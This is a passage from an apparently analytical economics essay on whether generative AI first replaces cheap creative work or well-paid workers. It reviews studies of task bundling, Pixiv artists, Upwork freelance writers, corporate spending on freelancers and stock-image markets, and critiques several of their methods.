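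GPT-4 is also an old model, and a problem designed to be too hard for it in 2023 may not be too hard for its successors. If so, experts gain more on a shrinking set of tasks, although better models could also help the best workers attempt more ambitious projects. Autor and Thompson (2026) warn in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI could reduce the value of most people's expertise while raising that of a few. In creative work, those few might be people with an unusual style. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that AI improves individual creative work but makes the results more alike, which should make a distinctive writer easier to notice.

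## The case that price does not set the order

AI can replace a $3,000 photograph before a $10 one, as the small campaign in the buyer's formula showed. Some economists think the price of a job matters much less to when it is automated than how its tasks fit together, how the buyer hires and what the buyer needs the result for.

Cheap work might be automated first for a reason other than its price. A product description is cheap partly because the client can fit the whole brief into a paragraph, so hundreds of freelancers can bid for it. The client can also give that paragraph to a chatbot. The simple brief would then cause both the low price and the early automation.

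### Work that comes apart

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job as two tasks, one of which AI can do. If the tasks are cheap to separate, the job is a weak bundle, and AI takes over its task while a person does the other. If they are expensive to separate, the job is a strong bundle, and the person keeps both tasks and uses AI as a tool.

Suppose a writer charges $500 for an article about a satisfied customer: $200 for the interview and $300 for the draft. AI can write the draft for $1. If passing on the interview notes and fixing misunderstandings costs $20, the client saves $279 by paying the writer only for the interview. But if the notes leave out much of what the writer learned, and repairing the AI's draft costs $350, the client should leave the whole job with the writer, even though the writer's price is the same $500 in both cases.

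Even a weak bundle doesn't lose work immediately, because the article now costs $221 and the client may order more. Writers' total pay falls only if orders grow less than 2.5-fold, since a writer now earns $200 per article instead of $500. In the model, weak bundles therefore lose work once demand is inelastic enough, meaning lower prices bring few extra orders. Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, a newsletter essay, describes this as the point where customers get little from further output.

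In *The task is not the job*, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may stay bundled together. The client may not know in advance which tasks will come up. Doing one task may make a worker better at another, as when a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. And when several contributors produce one result, it can be hard to tell who caused a failure. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu visited a Chinese customer-service company that still needed human agents after two years of using a specialised AI model. Routine calls turned delicate without warning, and a manager told Wu that switching between AI and people would cost too much. Customer service usually pays modestly, so this is a case of low-paid work surviving because it is hard to split, though it rests on one company's account.

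Garicano's other examples don't separate the effect of bundling from the effect of price. Online booking took over the routine part of travel agents' work, and their US employment is more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. Those who remain sell trip planning and luxury upgrades, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. But routine booking was also the cheap end of the trade, so anyone who expects cheap work to be automated first would have predicted the same outcome. Some of the rise in earnings may also come from low-paid agents leaving, which lifts the average even if nobody gets a raise. The forecast that US employment will grow by 5% for accountants and shrink by 6% for bookkeeping clerks has the same weakness, because accountants are better paid.

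*Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over similar routine work from both, such as arithmetic and spotting discrepancies. Yet wages rose for accounting clerks, who kept the more skilled part of their job, and fell for inventory clerks, who lost theirs. This evidence is about wages, though, and does little to show which job loses work first.

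Bundles can also weaken over time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a firm that pays people to wait whenever work passes from one to another. Keeping skilled workers waiting is expensive, so the firm also gives them neighbouring tasks. Once AI does one of those tasks and the worker only checks the result, the job needs less skill, waiting costs less, and the firm has less reason to keep the tasks together. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that a bundle can also preserve the senior job while eliminating the junior job that included the automated task. For example, a firm might keep an art director but lay off the assistant who cut out backgrounds.

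### Consistency across a long work

Some work is hard to automate because its parts have to match. The best evidence comes from Pixiv, a Japanese site where artists post anime- and manga-style pictures and comics. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style and cost about $10 a month. The next month, AI produced about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The generator relied partly on chance, so the same prompt could give a character a different shirt or guitar each time. That hardly matters in a single illustration, but a comic's characters have to look the same in every panel.

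Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to estimate the generator's effect. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them switched to making mostly AI pictures. The two groups' uploads had moved together before the launch, but in the six months after it, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'.

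Viewers paid less attention to each illustration. New bookmarks, which users add to save a picture, fell by 28.5 to 32.4% relative to comics. Artists depend on this attention to sell subscriptions and books. Competition from AI pictures seems to have contributed, because bookmarks fell further for game and comic franchises where AI pictures were more common. Uploads followed the same pattern, but the link was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.075). The most exposed illustrators stopped using some of the tags popular with AI posts and drew characters from more franchises.

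Pixiv is a useful test because viewers can browse both kinds of work for free, so price can't explain why AI spread through one and not the other. The study is less informative about premium work because it measures uploads and has no data on artists' total income. Uploads fell by about 15% among the "top 1%" of illustrators and rose by 7% among the bottom half, but the study defines that top 1% by how often they posted, not by how much they earned.

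In Kim and colleagues' data, uploads by commercial illustrators, who link to sites where they sell their work, held up slightly better than those of other illustrators. Kim and colleagues report a larger fall for the commercial group, 14.3% compared with 9.4% for the rest, but each figure is relative to comic artists of the same type, and commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists.

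The need for consistent characters may not protect comics for long. The study ends in March 2023, and newer image generators can copy a character from a reference picture. As the software improves at this, automation could spread from single pictures to comics and then to illustrated books. Longer works usually cost more, so a forecaster might mistake this spread from short to long works for a spread from cheap to expensive ones.

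### Ease of ending the contract

*AI's first substitution*, from Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and expense software, attributes the order to how companies hire. It argues that companies replace freelancers first because they can let freelance contracts lapse without severance pay or a personnel process. Freelancers also tend to sell defined tasks, such as a logo or a blog post, that require little knowledge of the company. The argument accompanies Stevens (2026), *Payrolls to Prompts*, which found that Ramp's customers were moving money from freelance marketplaces to AI providers.

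Suppose AI would save a company $1,000 a month on product descriptions. If a freelancer writes them, the saving starts at once. If an employee writes them and dismissal would cost $12,000 in severance and legal advice, the company needs a year to break even. It might reasonably wait, even though the work and the pay are the same.

Companies owe no severance to people they haven't hired, so if this argument is right, AI should also fill vacancies before it displaces existing staff. US companies that adopted AI hired fewer workers in their early twenties. This fits, but it could also be because novices tend to do simpler tasks.

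Freelance contracts are easy to start as well as to end. A reader of Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution*, the newsletter version of the argument, replied that most companies they knew had hired more contractors in the previous two years to keep staff numbers down. Those were usually continuing relationships, whereas marketplaces mainly show the bottom of the freelance market. This is one person's impression, but it exposes a problem with Ramp's explanation, which relies on contracts being easy to end. A contractor on a long project is as easy to drop as someone hired for a single logo, so if long-term contractors are keeping their work, having a defined task matters more than the lack of severance. Ramp compared spending on marketplaces with spending on AI. To isolate the effect of the contract, it would need to compare freelancers and employees doing the same tasks.

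### Proof of origin and liability

A newspaper buys a photograph of a flood as evidence that the flood happened and looked that way. An AI image may look just as convincing, but it isn't a record of anything. The extra risk of failure in the buyer's formula is therefore 100%, and better software won't reduce it. This makes proof of origin a more durable protection than consistency. It protects only work that people buy as evidence, so a newspaper can still illustrate an article about inflation with an AI picture of a shopping basket. Britain's competition regulator drew a similar line when it assessed editorial images separately from stock.

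Buyers may also value human origin for its own sake. Garicano cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the premium people paid for an exclusive item fell by half when a machine had made it. Human origin does go with a high price, because people who buy exclusive work are paying for that origin.

Liability can lead a client to prefer a human translator over an equally accurate AI. A client who needs a contract translated wants accurate work, but also someone to claim against if a mistranslated clause costs money. Suppose such an error would cost $50,000, of which the translator's insurer would pay $40,000. If the translator and the AI each have a 1% chance of making the error, the client's expected loss is $100 with the translator and $500 with the AI, so the AI has to save more than $400 to be worth using.

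Garicano points out that nobody can sue an AI agent, while banks, regulators and clients need someone to hold responsible. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), the summary of a talk, lists the same problem among the reasons AI can't take over positions of authority. But requiring a person's signature doesn't protect all the work behind it. A translator can sign off on a contract that AI drafted, and may then spend far fewer hours on it. An AI provider could also agree to pay for errors, which would remove the protection without any improvement in the software.

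### Where price and features predict different things

The cases that separate price from features are cheap jobs with a protective feature and expensive jobs without one. The prices below are illustrative.

| Job | If cheap work goes first | If skilled workers lose most | If features set the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 photograph of a school match for a local paper | Lost early | Little change, since AI can't attend the match | Survives, because it must show the real match |
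| $60 certified translation of a birth certificate | Lost early | Moves to cheaper translators | Translator still signs, though AI may write the draft |
| $50 comic page | Lost before a $1,500 book cover | Moves to cheaper artists who use AI | Lost after the cover, until AI can keep characters consistent |
| $5,000 slide deck from a consultant | Lost late | Moves to cheaper consultants who use AI | Lost early |

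Two consultants might charge the same daily rate but differ in their exposure to AI. Silicon Continent's *A New Year's letter to a young person* argues that a consultant who only makes slides is exposed, while one who spends half her time on client relationships and office politics is not.

Postings on Upwork give a rough idea of whether such cases occur. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Telemarketing and customer service, which are usually cheap, gained share, and so did contract law. Web development, which usually costs more, lost 1.98 percentage points, the largest fall of any category, and content writing lost 0.57 points. These changes don't follow price neatly, but the report gives no prices by category. Mobile development also gained 2.27 points, so some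 of the lost web work may have become app work.

### Scoring the features in advance

The obvious objection is that "it depends on the features" can explain any result. If comic artists had lost more than illustrators, the explanation could have been that comics repeat the same characters and backgrounds, which suits a machine. An allergy warning on a food label should be automated early because it is short and self-contained, but late because mistakes are dangerous. The theory makes no prediction unless its supporters specify in advance which feature counts for more, and they have little evidence for deciding that. Markus' Academy's summary of Garicano's talk acknowledges a lack of good research on which bundles will survive.

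Researchers can answer much of this objection by scoring the features before they know the outcome. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) described either a more complex or a less complex task to each firm, then asked how likely that firm would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Firms were less willing to use AI for the more complex task. Because the researchers set the task's complexity before the firms answered, they couldn't redefine it to fit the answers. The firms' actual decisions may still differ from their stated ones.

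Studies of actual markets haven't yet met that standard. Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 categories (68%, against roughly half by chance) fitted a simple pattern, in which work that people often do with ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and work they seldom do with it gained share. But they measured ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025, at the end of the period they tracked, so the pattern wasn't a prediction. Kim and colleagues also chose illustrators as the exposed group partly because AI pictures had flooded illustration after the launch.

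A proper test would use job advertisements from before the release of a new model. Raters who didn't know what happened next would score each job for the four features, and the researchers would publish a ranking before looking at the results. The buyer's formula could supply the weights, since it converts checking costs and the risk of failure into dollars. The researchers would then compare jobs with the same price but different scores, and jobs with the same score but different prices.

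Separability scores would go out of date as firms redesigned their jobs. Gans argues that researchers can't predict from AI exposure alone whether wages will rise or fall, so they have to measure how jobs change after AI arrives. On Upwork, postings that involve AI are already more likely to combine tasks that clients seldom requested together before. A separability score from 2023 may therefore describe jobs that clients no longer advertise.

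## Freelance writing: cheap jobs or well-paid writers?

Freelance platforms offer the most direct test of whether the cheapest work or the best-paid workers lose demand first, because they record both the jobs clients post and the people they hire. Researchers have found signs of both kinds of loss since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, partly because some counted jobs and others tracked individual workers.

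### Fewer posts for short and simple jobs

*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2024) compares the number of job posts on a large global freelancing platform for work that AI could easily automate, mainly writing and coding, with the number for work that needs manual skills. The data covered 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, according to an online summary of the paper by Empirical Economics of AI, whose editors are still checking their entries. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the automation-prone jobs fell by 21% relative to the manual ones. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

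According to the journal version of *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the automation-prone jobs that remained were more complex and better paid. That would happen if cheap jobs disappeared fastest. Suppose clients post 900 jobs at $50 and 100 at $500, and then 300 of the $50 jobs disappear. The average budget rises from $95 to $114 without anyone posting a better-paid job.

The average would also rise if clients combined several small tasks into one post. Chin and colleagues found something similar in Upwork posts that involve AI. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher than for other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours, so these clients were mostly buying more work.

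According to Stevens's summary of *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff et al., 2025), demand for writing and translation fell by the 20 to 50% cited earlier, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew. Demand for short jobs fell most. Short jobs are usually cheap, so this supports the claim that cheap work is automated first. But they also tend to have simple briefs, which could explain the result even if price played no role.

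Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used data on both job posts and bids from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted jobs into submarkets and compared those most exposed to language models with the rest. Clients posted fewer jobs in the exposed submarkets. Freelancers also left, but more slowly, so each remaining job attracted more bids.

Some freelancers moved into programming, which ChatGPT had made easier to learn. Those with higher earnings per bid and better ratings were the most likely to move, and freelancers who moved benefited financially. A skilled writer who loses writing jobs may therefore not have lost income, so a study that follows skilled writers needs data on their other work.

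### Did top freelancers lose more?

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) used the work histories of about 79,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023 to compare writers, copy-editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2.0% and its monthly income by 5.2%.

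A good record didn't protect writers. Freelancers with Upwork's "Top Rated" badge lost about 4.1% of their jobs, while those without it lost 1.7%. Hui and colleagues knew only who held the badge in April 2023, not who held it before ChatGPT's release.

INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 0.5% drop in job opportunities and a 1.7% drop in monthly income. This is the most widely quoted result, and the paper contains the same statement, but it can't be right. Doubling someone's earnings takes about seventy 1% increases, and seventy successive 1.7% cuts would remove 70% of their income, whereas the average loss was only 5.2%.

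The paper's tables give a much smaller effect. Hui and colleagues converted past earnings, jobs and income to a scale that works much like a logarithm. One unit on this scale means earnings about 2.7 times as high, not 1% higher. The effect on jobs is therefore roughly

**extra change in jobs = −0.005 × ln(ratio of past earnings)**

The multiplier for income is −0.017. A writer who had earned twice as much as another lost an extra 0.35% of jobs and 1.2% of income. One who had earned ten times as much lost an extra 1.2% of jobs and 3.9% of income. For a writer who had earned 1% more, the extra losses are about 0.005% and 0.017%, a hundredth of the published figures.

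The evidence for this smaller effect is also uncertain. The income estimate is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. In the paper's first version, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) split freelancers at the median of past earnings. Writers in the upper half lost an extra 1.2% of jobs, again significant only at 10%, and an extra 2.9% of income, which could easily be chance. The upper half's extra losses were much larger among freelancers who made images, at 7% of jobs and 14% of income.

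Hui and colleagues were less cautious in *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a Brookings article for general readers. They described the losses as especially pronounced among experienced, higher-priced freelancers and suggested skill compression as the reason. In the paper, they also considered that strong freelancers may do work that AI replaces more easily, or may have kept their prices high while a cheap substitute appeared. They couldn't choose between these explanations because they had no data on job posts or on who used AI.

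Their data on ChatGPT also end after five months. They show that a strong record didn't protect writers early on, but not that it made things worse for them.

### Three years of contracts on Upwork

Siddiq and Zhang have a much longer record, from January 2021 to March 2026. They started with the 201,857 profiles that an Upwork search returned in the final month and kept the 49,610 workers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and listed a type of work. These workers completed 2.26 million contracts over the period. More than half of all worker-quarters had no contracts, so a small group of busy freelancers did much of the work.

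Siddiq and Zhang gave each type of work an AI exposure score, based on the share of its tasks that a language model alone could help someone do in half the time or less. Translation has the highest score, 0.8, followed by creative writing at 0.67 and other writing at about 0.62. Accounting scores 0.2 and graphic design scores zero. Siddiq and Zhang then compared changes in the most exposed category with changes in unexposed work.

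They first asked whether clients' choices still depended on skill. For each quarter, they trained a model to predict a worker's contracts from four parts of the profile: self-description, education and past employment, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. They measured each part's importance by adding it to every possible combination of the others and averaging how much the prediction changed. In the most exposed work, the combined importance of the three skill-related parts fell by 7.8%, while the importance of the hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

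Some of this fall is arithmetic, because the four parts have to add up to predicted demand, which was falling anyway. The rise in the importance of price is more informative, but clients might have been using a high price as a sign of quality. Siddiq and Zhang therefore checked whether demand had moved toward cheaper workers. Before ChatGPT, workers with stronger profiles got more contracts than those with weaker ones, and workers with higher rates got more than those with lower rates, but both gaps narrowed afterward.

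| Change in the most exposed work, relative to unexposed work | Since ChatGPT | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Lead of workers with strong profiles | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Lead of higher-priced workers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

Translation is the most exposed work. Siddiq and Zhang assume that losses rise in proportion to exposure, so their estimates imply that contracts for writers fell by about 5.4% over the whole period and 7.4% in the last year, less than for translators.

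Workers with strong profiles are also only slightly more likely than others to charge high rates. The correlation between being in the top half on one measure and in the top half on the other is 0.07. A study that uses price to identify skilled freelancers on Upwork will therefore often pick the wrong ones.

The price result is the most useful for judging who lost work first. The two columns imply that the lead of higher-priced workers narrowed by only about 1% up to March 2025, and most of the change came in the following year. If lower-priced workers had lost jobs first, this lead should have widened in 2023 and 2024. It stayed almost level and then shrank, which fits the prediction that AI makes clients care less about who does the work. The timing also suggests that early studies ended too soon to capture much of this shift.

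### How far to trust the shrinking leads

Siddiq and Zhang's method can make busy writers' lead over occasional writers appear to shrink when it hasn't. Zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every worker's number of contracts before taking logs. Suppose a busy writer goes from ten contracts to five, and an occasional writer from two to one. Both have lost half their work, and the busy writer still has five times as many contracts. But with one added to each count, the busy writer goes from 11 to 6 and the occasional writer from 3 to 2, so the busy writer's lead appears to shrink by 18%.

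Workers with strong profiles started with far more contracts, so an equal percentage loss for everyone could explain part of their 6.2%. Higher-priced workers started with a smaller lead in contracts, so this problem affects their result less. The scale that Hui and colleagues used has a similar effect on small numbers, which may explain some of the extra losses among Top Rated freelancers.

Adding one also makes the overall loss look smaller. A worker who goes from two contracts to one loses half of them, but this counts as a fall of only a third on this scale. So the actual percentage fall in contracts was probably larger than 7.0%.

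Regression to the mean is another possible cause of the narrowing. Some workers were in the top group because 2021 and 2022 had been unusually good years for them, and they would have slipped back even without AI. Siddiq and Zhang ranked profiles by how much each had raised predicted demand before ChatGPT, and this ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with workers' actual number of contracts. The comparison with unexposed work corrects for this only if workers there slipped back equally. If demand for individual writers is more erratic than demand for individual accountants, some of the narrowing is unrelated to AI.

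Siddiq and Zhang also saw each profile only once, in March 2026. A writer who cut their rate from $60 to $30 in 2024 therefore counts as a $30 writer throughout. If the lower rate brought in work, clients would appear to have moved to cheaper writers when they had kept the same writer for less money. Rates do seem fairly stable. The March 2026 rates correlate at 0.85 with the same workers' hourly earnings before ChatGPT, although Siddiq and Zhang could check this only for hourly contracts, 39% of the total.

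The data exclude freelancers who closed their accounts before March 2026. If struggling low-priced writers were more likely to leave, those who stayed would look more successful than low-priced writers as a whole, and the estimated narrowing would be too large. The estimate would be too small if established writers were more likely to leave after losing work. Upwork could settle this by including closed accounts.

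The comparison group probably makes the overall loss look too small. Graphic design scores zero because the exposure measure covers language models, but image generators were reducing demand for designers during the same years. Siddiq and Zhang were therefore partly comparing writers with another group that AI had hurt.

The results are also less certain than they would be if all 49,610 workers were independent comparisons, because exposure varies only between the 102 types of work. To test how often chance could produce such results, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the types of work 2,000 times. For the last year, 17% of shuffles changed the strong-profile lead at least as much as the real scores did, and 12% changed the price lead at least as much. For the whole period, the figures were 35% and 41%. Neither change alone meets the usual 5% standard. But only 0.5% of shuffles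 narrowed both leads this much in the last year, which is better evidence that clients' choices have changed.

### What clients post and what companies spend

More recent data suggest that simple writing has continued to shrink as a share of job posts. According to Chin and colleagues, content-writing posts on Upwork fell at more than twice the rate of all posts between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of posts fell by about 31%, while the share for professional and business writing fell by about 20%. Business writing usually pays more, so this is weak evidence that cheaper writing is shrinking faster, though Chin and colleagues give no prices for either kind.

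Simple substitution by ChatGPT doesn't explain the changes in 20 of the 63 categories that Chin and colleagues compared. Six of these gained share even though people often use ChatGPT for that kind of work, and 14 lost share even though people rarely do.

The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if AI and freelancers appear compatible. Their report emphasises that there is no simple pattern of substitution, although about two-thirds of the categories fit one. The figure for content writing is more credible because it is bad news for Upwork.

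*The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* (Stephany, 2026) also cites Upwork's finding that contracts worth more than $1,000 increased in several fields after generative AI arrived. Stephany argues that AI takes over narrow, repetitive tasks first and leaves work that combines several kinds of expertise. The growth fits his argument, but it could also come from clients putting more tasks into each contract. Because the finding covers several fields together, it doesn't establish that expensive writing jobs increased.

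Pay for cheap work can also fall without the jobs disappearing, a loss that counting job posts would miss. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in 2025. One of them, who works in search-engine and social media marketing, said that clients still hired freelancers but offered her less because they could do the work with AI. Another said his community used to refuse to design a logo for less than $5, and that people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced competitors first, and then design templates and AI. Only three of the 30 described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common it is.

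Stevens studied the buyers, using payments made through Ramp by companies that were already paying freelance platforms in the first half of 2022. The platforms' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that had paid a platform in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

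Some of this decline would have happened without AI. Stevens chose companies because they were buying freelance work in 2022, and a company that pays a freelancer for a website doesn't need a new website every year. He tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing companies that had relied heavily on platforms with those that had relied on them less. The heaviest users spent about $0.03 more on AI for every $1 they cut from platforms, while a group that had relied on them somewhat less spent $0.30 more.

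The gap between these estimates makes it hard to say how much companies saved. Stevens counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company that replaced its freelancers with Google's or Microsoft's AI tools would seem to have spent nothing on AI. He also had no data on the time employees spent writing prompts and checking drafts. In the buyer's formula, the $0.03 is the price of the AI, and the cost of checking is added to it.

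Stevens can't tell whether companies cut cheap or expensive work because he combined spending on Upwork and Fiverr, where many small jobs are for sale, with spending on Toptal and Catalant, which supply screened specialists and business consultants. He also didn't separate writing from other services.

### How cheap jobs and well-paid writers can both lose

Well-paid writers also do cheap jobs, so they can lose work even if AI replaces only the cheap jobs. Suppose that each month clients post 100 articles at $50 each and 10 commissions at $1,000 each. Established writers do 60 of the articles and all the commissions, and newcomers do the other 40 articles. Then AI replaces 40 of the articles. Clients also become less willing to pay for experience, so established writers get only 25 of the remaining 60.

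| Illustrative month | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 articles | 100 | 60 | −40% |
| $1,000 commissions | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Contracts of established writers | 70 | 35 | −50% |
| Contracts of newcomers | 40 | 35 | −12.5% |
| Earnings of established writers | $13,000 | $11,250 | −13.5% |
| Earnings of newcomers | $2,000 | $1,750 | −12.5% |

Only cheap jobs disappear, yet established writers lose a larger share of their contracts than other writers do. The two groups lose almost the same share of their earnings.

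Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts, so a $20 product description weighs as much in their results as a $5,000 white paper. The shrinking leads they found could come largely from cheap jobs, or from clients giving large commissions to cheaper writers. Their contract data don't distinguish these possibilities, which would have very different consequences for experienced writers.

The evidence that simple, short writing jobs declined most is fairly strong, because studies using different data and methods have found it. The evidence that well-paid writers lost more than others is weaker, and the shift toward lower-priced workers became clear only in 2025. No study has sorted both writing jobs by price and writers by past earnings.

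### Is there a premium tier on Upwork?

Even the well-paid writers in these studies don't charge very much. In Hui and colleagues' data, the average freelancer asked for $28 an hour, and 95% asked for $75 or less. At $75, a writer would need almost 27 hours to earn $2,000. In 95% of months, freelancers made $570 or less on the platform. A contract worth more than $1,000 isn't necessarily premium work, since it could be 36 hours at the average rate.

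"Higher-priced" in Siddiq and Zhang's study means the top half of rates on Upwork. Many of these rates are ordinary for American clients, although they may be high where the freelancer lives. Only 16% of the freelancers in Hui and colleagues' sample were in the United States. Hui and colleagues say they don't know whether highly skilled workers on Upwork are also highly skilled compared with the general population.

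Because clients mostly commission premium writing privately, Upwork's data cover competition within the cheap and middle tiers. If higher-priced writers on Upwork are losing their lead, clients may see less difference between $60 and $30 writers, but that wouldn't show that they see little difference between a $60 writer and a well-known speechwriter. Premium writers might be unaffected, or they might be losing commissions that no platform records.

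### Data that would settle it

Upwork already has most of the data needed to compare cheap jobs with well-paid writers. Its records include the price of every contract, workers' earnings histories, past changes in hourly rates and which accounts have closed. Researchers could sort types of writing job by their prices before ChatGPT and writers by their earnings before ChatGPT, then track the number of contracts and the money paid.

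Researchers could then distinguish a loss of cheap jobs, whoever does them, from a fall in experienced writers' share of jobs at the same price. To isolate the effect of price, they would also need to compare jobs of similar length and complexity.

Hasan also proposes tracking the price clients offer for the same task over time and the share of jobs that new accounts win. Together, these measures would help show who bears the loss. If newcomers win fewer jobs while prices hold, AI is probably replacing the simple work they used to do. If newcomers win more jobs as prices fall, they are probably using AI to take work from established writers.

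To study premium writing, researchers need payment records from outside the platforms. Ramp processes invoices as well as card payments, so some of its records may cover writers whom companies hire directly. If Ramp can identify those writers, Stevens could track the same client's spending on $300 articles and $5,000 reports. It would be easier to separate Toptal and Catalant from Upwork and Fiverr, since he already has those payments. That would give a first indication of whether companies are also cutting back on expensive specialists.

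## Stock images: has the loss reached premium collections?

Clients commission premium writing privately, so researchers can hardly observe it. Stock images are easier to study because libraries sell pictures for anything from 27 cents to hundreds of dollars, and two of the largest, Getty Images and Shutterstock, publish quarterly accounts. If losses spread from cheap products to expensive ones, the subscription libraries should shrink first and the premium collections later.

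By autumn 2026 the cheap libraries were shrinking fast. At the premium end, large companies and newsrooms were spending more, while advertising agencies had been buying less for about two years.

### A library that began selling AI pictures

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image platforms, which they don't name. In December 2022 the company announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated pictures if they labelled them, and it began accepting them about six months later. It still refused AI pictures for what it calls editorial content, meaning news photographs and any image that shows a real brand.

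Goldberg and Lam used the ban to form a comparison group. They collected 3.3 million images under 1,841 narrow search terms and treated each term as a small market. Of these terms, 395 were brand names such as Starbucks and Chanel, for which artists couldn't sell AI images. The rest were ordinary subjects such as "tennis ball". Goldberg and Lam compared the two groups over 32 months using difference-in-differences.

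| Change in ordinary subjects relative to brand names, once the platform accepted AI pictures | All images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists publishing | +89% | −22% |
| New images that sold | +48% | −32% |
| Chance that a new image sells | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

The last row is the best evidence of substitution. The chance that a human-made image would sell fell by 5.6 percentage points, in a market where about 24% of new images had been selling. If artists had only uploaded fewer images, that chance would not have changed.

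The paper's introduction gives smaller increases, 78% for new images and 39% for sales, but these are raw coefficients from regressions on logarithms. The coefficients, 0.786 and 0.390, correspond to increases of 119% and 48%.

The growth in total sales is much less certain than the loss to human artists. Goldberg and Lam knew whether an image had ever sold, but not when, so they assumed each sale happened in the month of upload. When they spread sales over later months instead, total sales rose by only 13%, while sales of human-made images still fell by 34%.

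Uploads and sales of human-made images also fell before the platform accepted any AI pictures. In the six months after the announcement, uploads fell by 14% and sales by 13%, relative to brand names. Goldberg and Lam suggest that some artists left early and that the smaller selection attracted fewer customers. Customers may also have started making their own pictures with generators such as Midjourney and DALL-E, which were already available.

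AI added some variety. Goldberg and Lam measured how much each month's new images differed from the typical earlier image of the same subject. On their main measure, this difference grew by about 6%, although they report 28 to 35% in their introduction. It shrank by about 4% among human-made images.

### Which human-made pictures lost most

Goldberg and Lam couldn't test whether cheap images lost more than expensive ones, because the platform charges the same for every image. They did test quality, using a model trained on earlier sales to predict which kinds of images customers buy. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model would rank the sold one higher about 72% of the time.

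After the announcement, the average score of new human-made images rose, and Goldberg and Lam infer that weaker artists left first. But the rise was only 0.12 points, on an average of about 49, once AI images were on sale, and the human-made images that customers bought didn't improve measurably. The score also reflects popularity, so a good photograph of an unpopular subject would get a low one.

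Other evidence suggests that some successful artists left too. Goldberg and Lam measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares, which is higher in more concentrated markets. For human-made images it rose by 539 from an average of 1,400, roughly the change from seven equal sellers to five. They take this to mean that artists with substantial sales were among those leaving. But the index would also rise if only small sellers left, so the increase doesn't show which artists left.

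The type of subject made a clearer difference than quality.

| Ordinary subjects, relative to brand names | New human-made images | Human-made images that sold |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly without people | −23% | −31% |
| Mostly with people | −17% | −32% |
| Fewer images than the median subject | −13% | −23% |
| More images than the median subject | −25% | −38% |

Pictures of people usually cost more to produce, because the photographer has to hire models and the platform requires a signed release from anyone recognisable. Artists cut back less on these pictures than on others, but sales of them fell just as much. Higher production costs therefore did not protect artists from lost sales in this library, where customers pay the same for a picture of a staged family dinner as for one of a tennis ball.

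Popular subjects lost more than niche ones. This supports the claim that interchangeable work is automated first, since a customer who wants a handshake in an office has thousands of pictures to choose from. But AI developers probably also had more examples of popular subjects to train on, which would produce the same result even if customers didn't treat the pictures as interchangeable.

Human artists lost fewer sales in small subjects than in large ones, but AI pictures make up more of the supply in small subjects, because new images grew by about 163% there and 85% in large subjects. The abstract's warning that niche markets are most at risk refers to AI's share of the market, so it doesn't contradict the smaller loss of sales.

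The comparison with brand names has two drawbacks. First, artists who gave up on ordinary subjects could have started photographing branded products, which would make the losses look larger than they were. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with a comparison group weighted toward brands whose pictures least resembled the ordinary ones, and got largely the same results. Second, the platform banned AI pictures from editorial content, so the study can't show whether customers would have bought AI editorial pictures.

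### Getty's cheap and expensive lines

Getty Images sells to both ends of the market. Small businesses and individuals buy low-priced pictures on its iStock website. Under the Getty name, it sells large companies and media groups subscriptions to a service called Premium Access, and it licenses individual pictures to advertising agencies for campaigns.

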